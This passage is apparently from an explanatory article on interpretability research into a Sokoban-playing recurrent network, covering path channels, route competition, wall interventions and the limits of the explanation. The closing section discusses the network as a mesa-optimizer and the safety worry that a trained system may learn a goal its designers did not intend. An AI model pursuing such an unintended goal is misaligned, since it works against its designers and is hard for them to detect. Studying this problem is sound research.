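After one tick they are 0.70 and 0.60, after two 0.54 and 0.31, and after four 0.56 and 0. The slightly larger weight of "down" on itself breaks the tie. The real network uses gates instead of these formulas, but it also favours "down". In the level Taufeeque and colleagues followed, both routes were visible by the second tick, and the network settled the choice at the box four ticks later. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

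Walls produce negative activations in the path channels. The negative sign comes from the output gate, which can be negative because this network uses tanh for it instead of σ. The kernels that extend a path also carry these negative values back along it, which erases the last few squares and lets another route replace it. In one large level, the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change prevented a path from being erased in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but 48.9% for short-term ones, where competition between directions also produces negative values.

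The explanation also helped the researchers get the network to solve larger levels. On boards much larger than those in training, activations faded before the network finished planning a path. Multiplying the recurrent kernels by 1.2 strengthened the activations, and the network then solved zigzag levels of up to 25×25 squares instead of 15×15. Larger factors could make the activations chaotic.

### Why this network is easier to read

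The convolutional design gives every square its own memory, so a plan can appear as a map. Many channels are shifted by one or two squares, but the researchers could measure and correct the shift. Sokoban also has simple rules, and the agent's later moves show whether a label was right. Researchers have no comparable guide to what a unit deep in InceptionV1 should detect.

The plan also does not depend much on the cell state, the part of an LSTM that is hidden from view. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of each step lowered performance by only 21%, while doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level. Most of the memory therefore passes through the hidden state, which the researchers could observe.

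The explanation is still incomplete. It does not cover when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan. The extension pattern appears in averages over many kernels, but most individual kernels differ from it, often by a shift or an extra square. Nobody has deduced the network's success rate from its weights, so the explanation would not meet the Alignment Research Center's standard.

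The main findings recurred in other training runs. An automated version of the labelling found path channels and extension kernels in four more separately trained copies of the network, and suppression between directions in most of them.

### From plans to goals

It is less clear that the network searches for a solution than that it has a plan. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it compared the values of different plans and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search. The 2025 paper argues that the path channels act somewhat like such values, because targets strengthen a path, obstacles weaken it and the strongest direction wins. It calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. The evidence that routes compete is strong, but the label fits only if this kind of competition counts as evaluating plans.

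AI safety researchers worry that such a system might learn a different goal from the one its designers intended. In the Sokoban work, the researchers knew the intended goal and could guess what a plan would look like. With an unfamiliar agent, they might not know what to probe for.

Another difficulty is that a search for a unit that represents "shorter is better" could miss the network's preference for short routes, which comes from how fast paths grow. Training penalized every move, but the path channels do not seem to store a route's length. Short routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares from completion, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two,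 it chose the shorter one.
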